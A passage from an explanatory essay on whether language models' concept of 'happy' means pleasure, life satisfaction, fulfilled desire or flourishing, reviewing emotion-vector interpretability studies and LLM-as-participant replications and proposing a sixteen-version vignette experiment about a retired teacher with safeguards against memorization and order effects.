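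Arousal replicated less well, and the result depended on which model wrote the stories. The correlation with human ratings was at most 0.21 in both models with Apertus's stories, but reached 0.45 in Apertus and 0.41 in Gemma with Gemma's stories. Perhaps Gemma's stories differ more in intensity. Since "happy" and "fulfilled" differ mainly in arousal, the distance between them could also depend on the stories.

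Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, returned to the original scale, with 205,200 new stories by Claude Sonnet 4.5, but measured a different model that had only been pretrained. Valence correlated with human ratings at 0.72. Arousal reached 0.67, but only in late layers and with all 171 emotions included, so Hollowell doesn't count it as replicated. The valence result supports Anthropic's view that models get their emotion vectors from pretraining. It can't show how the model would respond to human fiction, because the stories still reflect Claude's idea of how emotions look.

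Hollowell also found much of the geometry in the model's static token embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that represent tokens before the model processes any context. Cheerful stories contain cheerful words, so averaging the embeddings of those words alone recovers much of the valence axis. Finding a valence axis is therefore not by itself evidence that the model computes how a character is doing.

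At least 52 per cent of Hollowell's vectors were most active on tokens that, by their structure, carry no concept. Even in documents that contained a vector's own emotion word, the vector was most active on that word only 6.1 per cent of the time. This may be harmless, since Tigges and colleagues' findings on commas suggest that the model stores summaries at such tokens. But it still makes the passages that most activate a vector a less reliable guide to what the vector represents.

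### A curved layout and a nine-emotion axis

All of these studies use stories written by models. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, instead used Reddit comments that human raters had labelled with emotions. They asked Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B to name the emotion in each comment and recorded the models' activity. They then trained a classifier on that activity to tell each pair of emotions apart, and used its accuracy as the distance between the two, so emotions that are harder to tell apart count as closer together.

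The resulting map significantly matched human ratings of valence and arousal in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers and 17 of Mistral's 32. It was roughly V-shaped, with neutral comments at the point, positive emotions along one arm and negative emotions along the other. Psychologists have found the same shape in people's ratings, because very pleasant and very unpleasant emotions both tend to be intense. The curvature is modest, and Choi and Weber conclude that straight directions are a good approximation. They used only the comments that each model had labelled correctly, about 19 per cent for Gemma and 14 per cent for Mistral, so the map may be tidier than the models' handling of emotion in general.

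The V shape creates a problem for measuring happiness. Quiet contentment is pleasant but not intense, so it would lie nearer to neutral than joy does. A "happiness" direction from neutral to joy would give a contented person a lower score than an overjoyed one, even if the contented person is more satisfied with life.

Valence can be found easily with little data. Radwan (2026), in *Nine Emotion Centroids*, wrote about fifty short passages for each of eight emotions and a neutral category, averaged a model's activity for each category, and took the direction along which the nine averages were most spread out. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this direction gave a random positive sentence a higher score than a random negative one 77 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent for a classifier trained on 6,920 labelled sentences.

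Removing the direction reduced three models' accuracy at classifying sentiment by between 5.5 and 37.2 percentage points, while removing random directions reduced it by at most 0.88 points. In the most affected model, Qwen3-8B, accuracy fell to 50.5 per cent, about the same as guessing. The models therefore rely on something very close to this direction to classify sentiment.

Radwan's method keeps only the direction of greatest spread. If a model also represents the difference between enjoying one's days and approving of one's life, the method is unlikely to reveal it using nine emotion categories. The method also failed seven tests on categorical concepts, such as kinds of object, so it can't be relied on to find every concept a researcher looks for.

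### Why the vectors don't settle the reading

The argument for interpreting the model's concept of happiness as pleasure is that the "happy" vector promotes words for excitement, clusters with joy and bliss, and is some distance from "satisfied" and "fulfilled". If the vector is the model's concept of happiness, that concept is about feeling good.

Sofroniew and colleagues asked for stories about characters who are feeling happy, so every story is about a felt state. They did the same for "satisfied" and "fulfilled", so even those vectors represent feelings of satisfaction and fulfilment. A person who judges their life a success without feeling much about it would rarely appear in such stories, and there would be no reason to include someone whose wish came true without their knowledge. The method could not have found a concept of happiness that goes beyond feeling.

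The choice of topics strengthens this effect. All the emotions share the same 100 topics, many of which are bad news, such as a denied scholarship or an invention that someone else has already patented. In one of the published "happy" stories, the inventor is delighted by the patent because it means an end to spending the family's savings and more time for fishing. When the researchers subtracted the average across emotions, they removed much of what happened to the characters and kept how they reacted. This is a sensible way to isolate an emotion, but the desire and flourishing readings need the removed information about success and circumstances.

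The correlation with human valence ratings also doesn't show which of the four readings of happiness the model has learned. Writers mostly use positive words for happiness in all four, so a model that used "happy" for any of them would have it at the pleasant end of the axis. The first two components account for only 41 per cent of the variance among the emotion vectors, and the remaining 59 per cent could include differences that nobody has interpreted.

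A probe's label can suggest that it measures more than it does. *Don't Ask* (2026) includes a "wellbeing" probe for small Llama models that separates a sad tone from a happy tone very well (*d* = 3.29 in one model and 3.74 in another). The probe therefore measures mood and isn't evidence of how well a life is going. No published probe seems to separate pleasure from life satisfaction or flourishing, although this research is moving quickly.

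The vectors also track a shorter span of time than happiness, which in any of the four readings can last for years, as in the question about John's four years of physics. Sofroniew and colleagues found that their vectors are "local", meaning that they represent whichever emotion is relevant to the current or upcoming phrase. If a cheerful man recalls a funeral, the vectors would presumably move toward sadness for a sentence or two and then back.

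The researchers also looked for a more lasting representation of a character's emotion. They generated dialogues in which a character has one of 15 emotions but may hide it, talk about something neutral, write a story or discuss other people. They trained a probe to identify that emotion throughout the dialogue. On held-out dialogues, the probe was right between 39 and 83 per cent of the time, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with 7 per cent for guessing. But on ordinary documents its readings were very low, and the passages that activated it most had little discernible emotional content. Sofroniew and colleagues suspect that it had learned quirks of the generated dialogues.

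Despite this failure, models may still have a concept of lasting happiness. A model can look back at earlier text whenever it needs to, so it may work out how someone's life is going only when a question comes up. Some evidence suggests that models do this with emotions. When a text says that one person is calm and another is not, and later refers to the calm one as "her", the "calm" vector becomes active again in the later layers. A probe that reads every token would miss information that the model retrieves only on demand.

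The vectors don't always follow a character's feelings, even at a given moment. In one test, a user reports feeling "really great" after taking Tylenol for pain, and only the dose varies. The "terrified" vector was more active in late layers at 8,000 milligrams, a life-threatening dose, than at 1,000, although the user feels equally good in both versions. The model was apparently representing the danger or preparing a worried reply. A vector can therefore respond to how bad a situation is when no one in it feels bad, and a test of whether the happiness concept tracks pleasure has to allow for that.

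Sofroniew and colleagues also found that after post-training, the "playful" and "enthusiastic" vectors were less active just before the assistant's replies, while "brooding" and "reflective" were more active. They used the same vectors for the model before and after post-training, assuming that the vectors keep their meaning. The comparison therefore leaves untested whether post-training changes what the model counts as happiness, as opposed to how cheerful the assistant is.

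The evidence supports only the conclusion that models have an internal representation of feeling happy, and that the feeling it represents is mostly pleasant and rather excited. Whether models use that representation to decide if a person is happy is a separate question.

### An experiment that could tell the readings apart

A better experiment would start from separating cases instead of emotion words. For pleasure and life satisfaction, it could use four versions of each story, like those about John. Let *A* be the model's average activity when the character feels good and is satisfied, *B* when he feels good and is dissatisfied, *C* when he feels bad and is satisfied, and *D* when he feels bad and is dissatisfied. Then

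pleasure vector = ½ [(*A* + *B*) − (*C* + *D*)]

satisfaction vector = ½ [(*A* + *C*) − (*B* + *D*)]

Each of these is a contrast vector, which captures how the model's activity changes when one feature changes and the other is balanced. Social media posts can be adapted for the mismatched versions, such as one in *Two Americas of Well-Being* (2025) by someone who isn't where they want to be in life but is having a wonderful night with friends.

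A pair of stories that tests for desire satisfaction must keep the outcome the same. For example, a stranger could recover from an illness in both versions without the main character ever finding out, but the character hoped for the recovery in only one. If the stranger recovered in one version and died in the other, the vector would mostly represent good news. A pair for flourishing could describe a contented person who wants little, with close friends and absorbing work in one version and neither in the other.

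It would be better to record the model's activity just before it answers a question about the character than to average over the whole story, which would mix many local emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues found that emotion readings at the token just before the assistant's reply predicted the reply's emotion much better (*r* = 0.87) than readings at the end of the user's message (*r* = 0.59). The stories should come from several models and some human writers, because the source affected arousal so much. Half of the stories should be held out to check that each vector identifies its own feature in stories not used to build it.

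The experimenter would next compare each contrast vector with a vector for "happy". Anthropic's version is a poor choice on its own because the method that produced it picked out feelings. The experimenter could instead take the model's average activity just before it answers that someone is happy and subtract its average activity just before it answers that someone isn't. The result would also include the general difference between saying yes and no, which the experimenter would need to measure on unrelated questions and remove.

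As an invented example, suppose the model's activity has only five numbers. The first is general positivity, and the other four are specific to pleasure, satisfaction, desire and flourishing, in that order. Let the "happy" vector be (4, 2, 1, 1, 0). Each contrast vector has a 2 for positivity, a 2 for its own conception of happiness and 0 elsewhere, so the pleasure vector is (2, 2, 0, 0, 0) and the satisfaction vector is (2, 0, 2, 0, 0).

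| Contrast vector | Cosine similarity with "happy" | After removing general positivity |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Life satisfaction | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Desire | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Flourishing | 0.60 | 0.00 |

In the first column of results, all four readings look like part of the concept of happiness because they share its positivity. This includes flourishing, which contributes nothing of its own. After positivity is removed, the "happy" vector contains mostly pleasure, with some satisfaction and desire. If "happy" had been (4, 0, 0, 0, 0), all four similarities would have been 0.71 before the removal, and nothing would have been left to compare afterwards. "Happy" would then be a fully merged concept, meaning only that things are good.

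In a real model, nobody knows in advance which direction represents general positivity. Radwan's axis is one candidate, but it comes from emotion passages and may already encode a good deal about pleasure. If so, removing it could make pleasure look less important than it is. The experimenter would have to try several versions of the axis, including one built from good and bad news that affects nobody's feelings.

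The last step is steering, because a model can have similar directions for two concepts without using one to judge the other. The experimenter would add the satisfaction vector to the model's activations while it reads about a character, then ask whether the character is happy, feels good, is satisfied, has what he wants and has a good life. If only the answer about satisfaction changes, the model treats satisfaction as separate from happiness. If the answer about happiness also changes, satisfaction may be part of the model's concept of happiness.

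The model may also infer good feeling from satisfaction, and happiness from good feeling, much as Reuter and colleagues' participants inferred satisfaction from good feeling. Asking the model directly about John's feelings helps to detect this. If steering with satisfaction makes the model answer that the gloomy John is happy but still feels bad, the inference can't explain the change. Steering with pleasure instead would show whether good feeling is enough for the model to call the cheerful John happy.

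Steering would have to be gentle, because a model's answers mean little if it can no longer process the story. Random vectors of the same length would show how much any disturbance changes the answers. Some models may not respond even to a vector that they normally use. Radwan could steer Llama and Mistral models with the valence axis but not Qwen or Gemma models, even though removing the same axis made two Qwen models much worse at judging sentiment. The experiment should therefore also remove each contrast vector in turn. If removing the pleasure vector stopped a model from calling the cheerful but dissatisfied John happy, and removing each of the other three did not, that would be much better evidence for the pleasure reading than any emotion vector has provided so far.

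## Giving models the experiments used on people

Researchers could test what a model's use of "happy" tracks more directly by giving it the stories that Reuter, Phillips and their colleagues gave to people and asking it the same questions. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment, so it is an open question whether a language model would call the cheerful but dissatisfied John happy, or rate a contented poisoner as less happy than a contented nurse.

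Researchers have given models many other vignettes. The closest to the happiness studies is one by Joshua Knobe, who also worked with Phillips on the story about Maria. A company chairman approves a profitable programme and says he doesn't care how it affects the environment. When the programme harms the environment, 82 per cent of people say he harmed it intentionally, but when it helps, only 23 per cent say he helped it intentionally. Morality seems to affect how people use "intentionally", a word that looks purely descriptive, and Phillips and colleagues claim the same about "happy".

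Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, reran Knobe's chairman study and seven others on GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2. All four models' answers showed Knobe's effect. Every response from the models other than Llama 2 called the harm intentional, and none called the help intentional. This doesn't show that morality would also affect how the models use "happy". Philosophers had been writing about the chairman for twenty years, so the models may have learned the published finding along with the story.

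### Answers with almost no spread

Unanimous answers like these were common in older models. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024), in *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, gave GPT-3.5 the materials of 14 studies from Many Labs 2, in which psychologists repeated well-known experiments on thousands of people. They ran the model about 1,000 times per study, at a setting that normally produces varied text. In six of the studies, nearly all runs gave the same answer to a central question, so Park and colleagues couldn't run their planned analysis. Of the other eight, three reproduced the original result.

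Some of the uniform answers depended on the order of the options. When asked about its politics, GPT-3.5 chose the last option, "strongly conservative", in 99.6 per cent of runs. When Park and colleagues reversed the list, it chose "strongly liberal", which was now last, in 99.3 per cent. In a version of Knobe's story, over 99 per cent of runs gave the chairman the highest degree of praise for helping the environment, but 96 per cent gave him none when the scale was reversed. Six of the nine uniform answers stayed the same when the order was reversed, including the answer that it is wrong to push a man in front of a trolley to save five people.

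One of the eight analysable studies asked how satisfied people are with their relationship and with their life as a whole. People who are more satisfied with one tend to be more satisfied with the other, but across runs of GPT-3.5 the two answers were negatively correlated, whichever question came first. Comparing only the average ratings would not have revealed the negative correlation.

A thousand runs of one model are also very different from a thousand people. A model gives each possible next token a score *z*, and the probability that token *i* comes out is

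e^(*z*ᵢ ÷ *T*) ÷ Σ e^(*z*ₖ ÷ *T*)

where *T* is a setting called the temperature. If "yes" scores 5 higher than "no" and no other answer is possible, "yes" comes out 99.3 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1, and 92.4 per cent of the time at a temperature of 2. Running the prompt again and again gives a better estimate of this one probability, but it doesn't add respondents.

*Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025), which uses the same 14 studies, warns that low variance can hide differences between conditions and bias the tests that measure effect size. The bias could be large in the happiness studies. In Phillips and colleagues' stories about the nurse, the janitor and the uncle, the good agents scored 0.90 points higher than the bad ones, with *d* = 0.66, which implies that the ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4. A model with the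 same averages but a standard deviation of 0.3 would have *d* = 3. A standard deviation that small is plausible, since the models' blame ratings in Almeida and colleagues' version of the chairman story had an average standard deviation of 0.30, compared with 1.32 for people. Comparing people and models in points on the scale is therefore safer than comparing them by *d*.

### When one word changes the story

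Two versions of a happiness vignette may differ only in a word such as "satisfied" or "dissatisfied", so the test works only if the model takes that word into account. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) found that several models often failed to account for such small changes in wording. They reworded 30 short descriptions of good or bad acts, changing the meaning of each but keeping most of its words. Then 374 Americans rated either the original or the reworded items from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical), and four models rated both.

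| Act, original / reworded | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him / to shave him | −2.94 / 0.48 | −3.90 / −3.82 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully / rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 / −1.35 | 3.86 / 3.81 |
| Setting traps for stray cats / for rats | −2.78 / 1.24 | −3.96 / −1.59 |
| Average size of the change, all 30 items | 2.20 | 0.42 |

On the original items, every model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or higher. On the reworded items, the correlations fell to between 0.46 and 0.64. Llama-3.1 70b's ratings changed by 1.18 points on average, more than GPT-4o-mini's, but often not on the items where people's ratings changed. Centaur, a version of that Llama model trained further on about ten million human responses from psychology experiments, did hardly any better, with an average change of 1.25 points.

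Schröder and colleagues conclude that models generalize by similarity of wording, not meaning, and that psychologists shouldn't use them as participants. The first conclusion is probably too general. All four models are old by the standards of 2026, and a reader could take some of the stranger reworded items (one involves an "elderly mosquito") for misprints, although the instructions warned against that. But the result shows how a happiness experiment could go wrong. A model that overlooked "dissatisfied" would call John happy, and the experimenter would conclude that satisfaction doesn't matter to its concept of happiness.

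More recent models seem much less sensitive to changes in wording that don't affect meaning. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave 100 moral scenarios to five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Twenty of the scenarios formed ten pairs with the same meaning in different words, and the models gave both members of a pair the same verdict 90 to 100 per cent of the time. This figure is rough because there were only ten pairs. It also measures a different ability from the one Schröder and colleagues tested, because a model that ignored the details of every story would still give paraphrases the same verdict.

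Madur's main question was whether models judge differently in "thinking" mode, in which they write out reasoning before answering. Turning it on changed 1 to 9 per cent of verdicts, depending on the model. It more often changed the ethical theory that the model named as its basis, in 9 to 19 per cent of scenarios. If judgements about happiness are similar, a model's answer about whether John is happy will be more stable than its answer about which theory of happiness it accepts. The average length of the reasoning ranged from 33 tokens for Claude to 2,639 for Qwen3.5, so "thinking mode" isn't a single condition that an experimenter can compare across models.

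The models disagreed on 21 of the scenarios when they answered without thinking first. On average, 5.4 of the ten possible pairs of models agreed on each of these. With thinking, the average rose to 6.7, though Madur notes that this increase wouldn't be statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Philosophers also dispute many of these scenarios. Cases that separate the readings of happiness are disputed too, so different models may well disagree about them, and a result from one model shouldn't be generalized to others.

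### The same verdict for different reasons

A model that takes account of every word may still reach the same verdict as people in a different way. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) used a story about a physician, Dr Bauer, who learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for treatments that never took place. Depending on the version, Dr Bauer keeps quiet or reports the fraud to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Two groups of people (125 and 742) had already rated Dr Bauer's character and motives from 1 to 6. Wu and Dreher collected the same ratings from five models, with 200 simulated respondents for each version.

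The models' average ratings of Dr Bauer's character correlated with those of the first human group at 0.90 or higher, but their ratings of Dr Bauer's motives differed from people's. Every model rated a physician who reported the fraud as more motivated by helping others than one who kept quiet (by 0.65 to 3.52 points), while people rated the two about the same (a change of −0.01). People suspected the whistleblower of more hostility toward the colleague (+0.66), while the models' ratings showed small or inconsistent changes (−0.38 to +0.49).

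A model's average ratings can also correlate strongly with people's when the model misses a distinction that people make. Across only four versions of the story, Llama-3.1-8B's averages had a correlation of 0.92 with people's, but it rated the physician who kept quiet and the one who went to the newspaper almost identically (4.09 and 4.08). People's ratings clearly favoured disclosure over silence.

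Models are particularly weak at reproducing *interactions*, in which the effect of one feature depends on another. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (2024) describes a rerun of 156 psychology and management experiments on GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. As Wu and Dreher summarize the results, the models reproduced the effects of single features more reliably than interactions, and often exaggerated effects. This matters for happiness because a theory like Sumner's, which requires a happy person both to feel good and to be satisfied, predicts an interaction between the two.

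The most favourable evidence comes from *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, a 2026 paper in *Nature* by Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues. They had GPT-4 simulate the answers of representative Americans in 70 survey experiments, which had measured 469 effects in 119,330 people. The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones, about as well as people's pooled forecasts, but the predictions were systematically too large. (*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, gives a correlation of 0.85 for a slightly different set of 476 effects.) The correlations remained high for experiments that had not been published or posted by the time GPT-4's training data ended, so memorization can't explain all of the success.

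A model with this ability might well predict how people would rate John, but predicting what Americans will answer is a different task from answering the question. A sociologist, for example, can predict how people in another country will vote without sharing their opinions.

### Sixteen versions of one story

An experiment on happiness could vary all four readings at once. The writer would include or leave out each of four features in a story: good feeling (P), satisfaction with life (S), a fulfilled desire (D) and flourishing (F). This gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 versions. The example below is about a retired teacher called Ruth.

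| Feature | Present | Absent |
|---|---|---|
| Good feeling (P) | She is cheerful on most days | She is low and irritable on most days |
| Satisfaction (S) | Looking back, she judges that her life has gone well | Looking back, she judges that her life has gone badly |
| Fulfilled desire (D) | What she wants most is for the village school where she once taught to stay open | What she wants most is for it to close, so that the pupils can go to a better one nearby |
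| Flourishing (F) | She has close friends and has become an expert on local birds | She has no close friends and fills her days with quiz shows |

In every version the school stays open, Ruth never hears any news of it, and she has never much cared whether she has friends or hobbies. Whether her desire is fulfilled depends only on what she wished for, as in the pair of stories about the stranger's recovery, so the stories that fulfill it don't also contain better news. Because she cares little about friends and hobbies, having them in the flourishing version doesn't fulfill extra desires.

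This makes D a very strict test. A model might give no weight to a wish that comes true without the person's knowledge, but a lot of weight to getting a job one wanted. A second set of stories could let Ruth hear the news but state that her mood and her opinion of her life stay the same. The flourishing feature also leaves out virtue. Adding virtue as a fifth feature would double the versions to 32, so separate stories with believable wrongdoers, like Kneer and Haybron's slaveholder, would probably be a simpler way to test it.

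After reading one version, the model rates whether Ruth is happy from 1 to 7. The experimenter then fits

rating = b0 + bP·P + bS·S + bD·D + bF·F + interactions

where each capital letter is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent. The rating when all four are absent is b0, and bP is the number of points that good feeling adds when the other three are absent. An interaction such as bPS·P·S adds points only when good feeling and satisfaction are both present.

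Besides b0 and the four single effects, the full equation has six interactions between two features, four among three, and one among all four. With 16 coefficients for 16 versions, it would fit the ratings of any one story perfectly and leave no way to estimate the error. The experimenter therefore needs many stories with different characters and circumstances. If the effect of good feeling varies between stories with a standard deviation of 0.8, for example, the average over 40 stories has a standard error of 0.8 ÷ √40, or about 0.13. Rerunning Ruth's story a thousand times wouldn't reduce this error, because it gives no information about other stories.

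### What each reading predicts

The table shows idealized predictions for a model that rates a happy person 6 and an unhappy person 2. The blend is one invented example, with bP = 2, bS = 1, bD = 0.5 and bF = 0.5.

| Concept | Only P | Only S | Only D | Only F | P and S | All four | Effects above zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | bP |
| Life satisfaction | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | bS |
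| Desire | 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 6 | bD |
| Flourishing | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 6 | bF |
| Blend | 4 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 6 | All four |
| Hybrid: feeling and satisfaction both required | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | Only bPS |

All six concepts agree when every feature is present and when none is, so only the mixed versions can distinguish them.

Leaving out the interactions would be a mistake. Suppose a model has the hybrid concept, and the experimenter fits only the four single effects. Good feeling raises the rating by 4 points in the half of the versions where Ruth is satisfied and has no effect in the other half, so its estimated effect is 2. Satisfaction also has an estimated effect of 2, for the same reason. The experimenter would report a blend that gives equal weight to feeling and satisfaction, even though the model never calls someone happy who has only one of them.

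Real results would be harder to interpret. Some objective lists of goods include enjoyment, so a model with a flourishing concept of that kind would also have a positive bP. The scale's upper limit can also create false interactions. If good feeling alone brings the rating to 6.5, satisfaction can add at most half a point, so it will seem to matter less for cheerful people. Asking for a yes or no and analysing the log-odds of "yes", ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), would reduce this problem because log-odds have no upper limit.

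If a model has merged the four readings, its ratings of the mixed versions would vary from story to story for no apparent reason. The average effects might look the same as those of a blend, so the experimenter also has to report how much each effect varies across stories.

### Comparing the results with people's

Reuter and colleagues' second study provides a human benchmark for two of the four effects. The cheerful but dissatisfied John averaged 5.14, and the satisfied but gloomy John averaged 3.23. If the effects simply add, these averages equal b0 + bP and b0 + bS, so bP − bS = 1.91. (This is twice the earlier difference of 0.96 because that calculation coded each feature as +1 or −1 instead of 1 or 0.) The same calculation gives about 1.5 for their first study and 1.01 for the story about John's marriage. In the table, the difference is 4 for the idealized pleasure concept, −4 for the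 life-satisfaction concept, 1 for the blend and 0 for the hybrid.

The benchmark is rough. John is dissatisfied because his proof fails, so the physics story probably changes his satisfaction, whether he gets what he wants, and how much he achieves. If so, 1.91 is the effect of good feeling minus the combined effect of these three. There are also no human averages for Ruth's kind of fulfilled desire, or for flourishing separated from everything else. The experimenter should therefore give the same 16 versions to people and have each person read only one.

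### Safeguards

Each safeguard in the table deals with a different way in which the ratings could mislead.

| Safeguard | Failure it catches |
|---|---|
| New, unpublished stories | The model repeats a published result |
| Reversed answer scale and reversed order of facts | The model picks an option by its position, or relies on whatever came last |
| Paraphrases with the same meaning | The answer depends on one particular phrase |
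| Comprehension questions | The model missed or overrode a fact in the story |
| Base and assistant versions of the model | Post-training changed the answers |
| Answer probabilities as well as single answers | An effect is too small to change the most likely answer |
| A rating that has nothing to do with happiness | Any pleasant detail raises every rating |

Memorization is a serious concern because the papers about John and the nurse are public. *Using Large Language Models to Replicate Human Subject Studies* recommends keeping prior data from the experiment out of both the procedure and the training data, but notes that this is hard to guarantee. Changing John's name wouldn't be enough. The original stories would still be worth running alongside new ones, because a model that matches people's answers on the originals but not on the new ones has probably learned the published result.

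When an experiment uses reversed orders, the experimenter should look at the results for each order separately before averaging them. GPT-3.5 gave the chairman the most praise (7) in one order and none (1) in the other. The average is 4, which looks like a moderate opinion even though neither answer was moderate.

The comprehension questions should cover all four features: whether Ruth feels good, is satisfied with her life, has what she wants most, and has close friends. In people, answering such questions can influence the answer about happiness, and vice versa, but a model can answer each question in a fresh conversation containing only the story. If the model says that the dissatisfied Ruth is satisfied, as about a third of Reuter and colleagues' participants said of the cheerful John, her story isn't a separating case for that model. Dropping every story with a wrong answer could bias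 the results, so the experimenter should report them both with and without those stories.

A base model, which has only been pretrained, doesn't reliably follow instructions, so the experimenter could present the story as a page from a completed questionnaire and measure the probability the model gives each number in the answer space. Comparing the base model with the assistant matters because post-training can shift particular judgements. In one of Almeida and colleagues' studies, GPT-4 was less willing than people to call a lie morally required, even when the truth would kill a patient, and they suspect that OpenAI's training may be responsible. If an assistant rated a cheerful wrongdoer as unhappy and its base version didn't, a likely cause would be that developers had trained the assistant to disapprove of wrongdoing.

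Assistants also sometimes fail to give a usable answer. In the same study, Claude 2.1 failed 73 per cent of the time and Llama 2 failed every time. If failures are more common with some versions of a story than with others, the remaining answers could be misleading.

As an example of what answer probabilities add, suppose a model gives these probabilities to its ratings of a cheerful Ruth.

| | 4 | 5 | 6 | Average |
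|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied with her life | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 4.8 |
| Dissatisfied | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 4.6 |

The most likely rating is 5 in both cases, so single answers would suggest that satisfaction has no effect, but the probabilities show an effect of 0.2 points. If a company doesn't reveal the probabilities, the experimenter can estimate them from repeated runs. Thinking mode also requires repeated runs, because the final rating depends on reasoning that differs from run to run.

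The unrelated rating checks for general positivity. *Value Entanglement* (2026), which concerns models that conflate different kinds of good, has a model rate sentences for how moral they are and, separately, for how grammatical they are. A happiness experiment could similarly have the model rate how well written each story is. If Ruth's friendships raise that rating as much as they raise her happiness rating, the increase in her happiness rating is only weak evidence that the model has a flourishing concept of happiness.

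### Why matching people's averages isn't enough

A model could pass all these checks, give the two mismatched Johns exactly 5.14 and 3.23, and still have a different concept of happiness from people's, because those two averages don't determine bS, the weight of satisfaction. The averages fit b0 = 3.23, bP = 1.91 and bS = 0, but they also fit b0 = 2.14, bP = 3.00 and bS = 1.09. A John who feels good and is satisfied would score 5.14 with the first set of values and 6.23 with the second.

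Matching all 16 averages would rule out such examples, but an average over people doesn't describe any one person's concept. If 85 per cent of participants rated the cheerful but dissatisfied John 5.6 and the other 15 per cent rated him 2.5, the average would be about 5.14. A model that always answered 5 would be close to that average but would match neither group. It is also hard to recreate the minority by asking the model to answer as different people. In Wu and Dreher's study, changing the simulated respondent's age, gender and student status made little difference to the ratings.

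A model and a person could also give a wrongdoer the same low happiness rating for different reasons. Many people seem to doubt that he really feels good. A model might accept that he does but lower the rating anyway because he is a bad man. The average ratings would match, even though the model's concept of happiness would have a moral component that those people's concept lacks. Asking about his feelings would reveal the difference in this case, as the questions about motives did for Dr Bauer.

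Finally, a model trained on many psychology papers may respond to a short story followed by a seven-point scale by predicting the typical participant's answer. It might use "happy" differently when a user asks whether to leave a dull job that they are proud of. Researchers can check this by asking the model, for each version of Ruth's story, whether she is happy and how most people would answer that question. They can also put her situation into an ordinary request for advice, with no scale or other sign of an experiment, and see whether the same features still matter.

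## Estimating life satisfaction and reading mood from text

The stories about Ruth leave "happy" undefined to test how a model interprets the word. Many researchers instead name one construct, such as life satisfaction, and have a model estimate how much of it a text or a person shows. If a model can do this without confusing satisfaction with mood, it has learned the difference between them, whichever meaning it gives "happy" when the word is undefined.

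### Two labels for each post

The largest project of this kind is *Two Americas of Well-Being*, which uses 2.6 billion Twitter posts with a US location. A fine-tuned language model, one given extra training for a narrow task, labels posts separately for life satisfaction and for happiness, here meaning momentary feeling. A post scores high on life satisfaction if the writer sounds content with their life as a whole, for example with where they live or how things have turned out. It scores high on happiness if the writer expresses joy about a particular moment, and low if they express sadness.

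A post can score high on one label and low on the other. The writer who isn't where they want to be in life but is having a wonderful night with friends scores low on satisfaction and high on happiness. Another writer, who is grateful for what they have built over the years but can't shake off today's sadness, gets the opposite scores. These two writers resemble the two mismatched Johns. However, the researchers invented both posts to illustrate the scheme, and each post describes the writer's mood separately from their judgment of their life, which few real posts do.

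Iacus, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *The Human Flourishing Geographic Index*, fine-tuned a small version of Meta's Llama 3.2 on 4,581 posts whose labels human coders had checked. They prompted the model to rate each post as low, medium or high on whichever of 46 aspects of well-being applied, including "happiness" and "life satisfaction". The prompt names these aspects but doesn't define them, so the model learned the definitions from the training posts.

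The labels therefore show that a model can apply a distinction researchers have taught it, but not which reading it uses by default. Even listing "happiness" and "life satisfaction" as separate items could lead a model to treat them differently.

The training labels were also imperfect. Several language models first proposed labels for every post, and the 12 coders then rejected the ones they considered wrong. If no model had noticed that a post expressed satisfaction, the coders may never have considered that label. In one published training example, someone complains that they won't be able to sleep for the rest of the week. The approved answer rates the post low on happiness, life satisfaction, hope and belonging to society. The writer doesn't say how they judge their life, so the life satisfaction rating rests on the same inference that led some participants in Reuter and colleagues'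 study to think the gloomy John was dissatisfied.

*Two Americas of Well-Being* gives the model's accuracy as about 0.87, depending on the aspect of well-being. Iacus and colleagues report 0.88 for the final version, but they trained it on 98 per cent of the labelled posts, leaving only about 92 for testing. When they trained on roughly half of the posts and tested on the other half, accuracy was 0.76. GPT-4 scored 0.86 on that test half without fine-tuning, although the coders had seen its suggestions, among others.

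The figures from Iacus and colleagues all pool the 46 aspects. A model could match them even if it reused its happiness rating for life satisfaction whenever a post was unclear. Testing for this would require measuring accuracy on posts where the correct ratings for life satisfaction and happiness differ.

### How far the labels come apart

To compare places, the researchers count a low rating as −1, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1, then average the scores over each county's posts. Across about 3,140 US counties, average life satisfaction and average happiness correlated at 0.81 in 2014, 0.44 in 2022, and 0.50 to 0.61 in the years between.

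Also, as counties become more rural, average life satisfaction rises and average happiness falls. This could not have happened if the model had been producing one rating under two names.

The paper's regressions look like further evidence, but they add less than they seem to. With happiness held fixed, each step on a nine-step scale from urban to rural makes a positive life-satisfaction average 1.4 percentage points more likely. With life satisfaction held fixed, each step makes a positive happiness average 0.7 points less likely. Opposite signs like these can appear even if only one of the two measures has anything to do with rurality. Suppose that happiness is unrelated to rurality and that

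satisfaction = happiness + *a* × rurality

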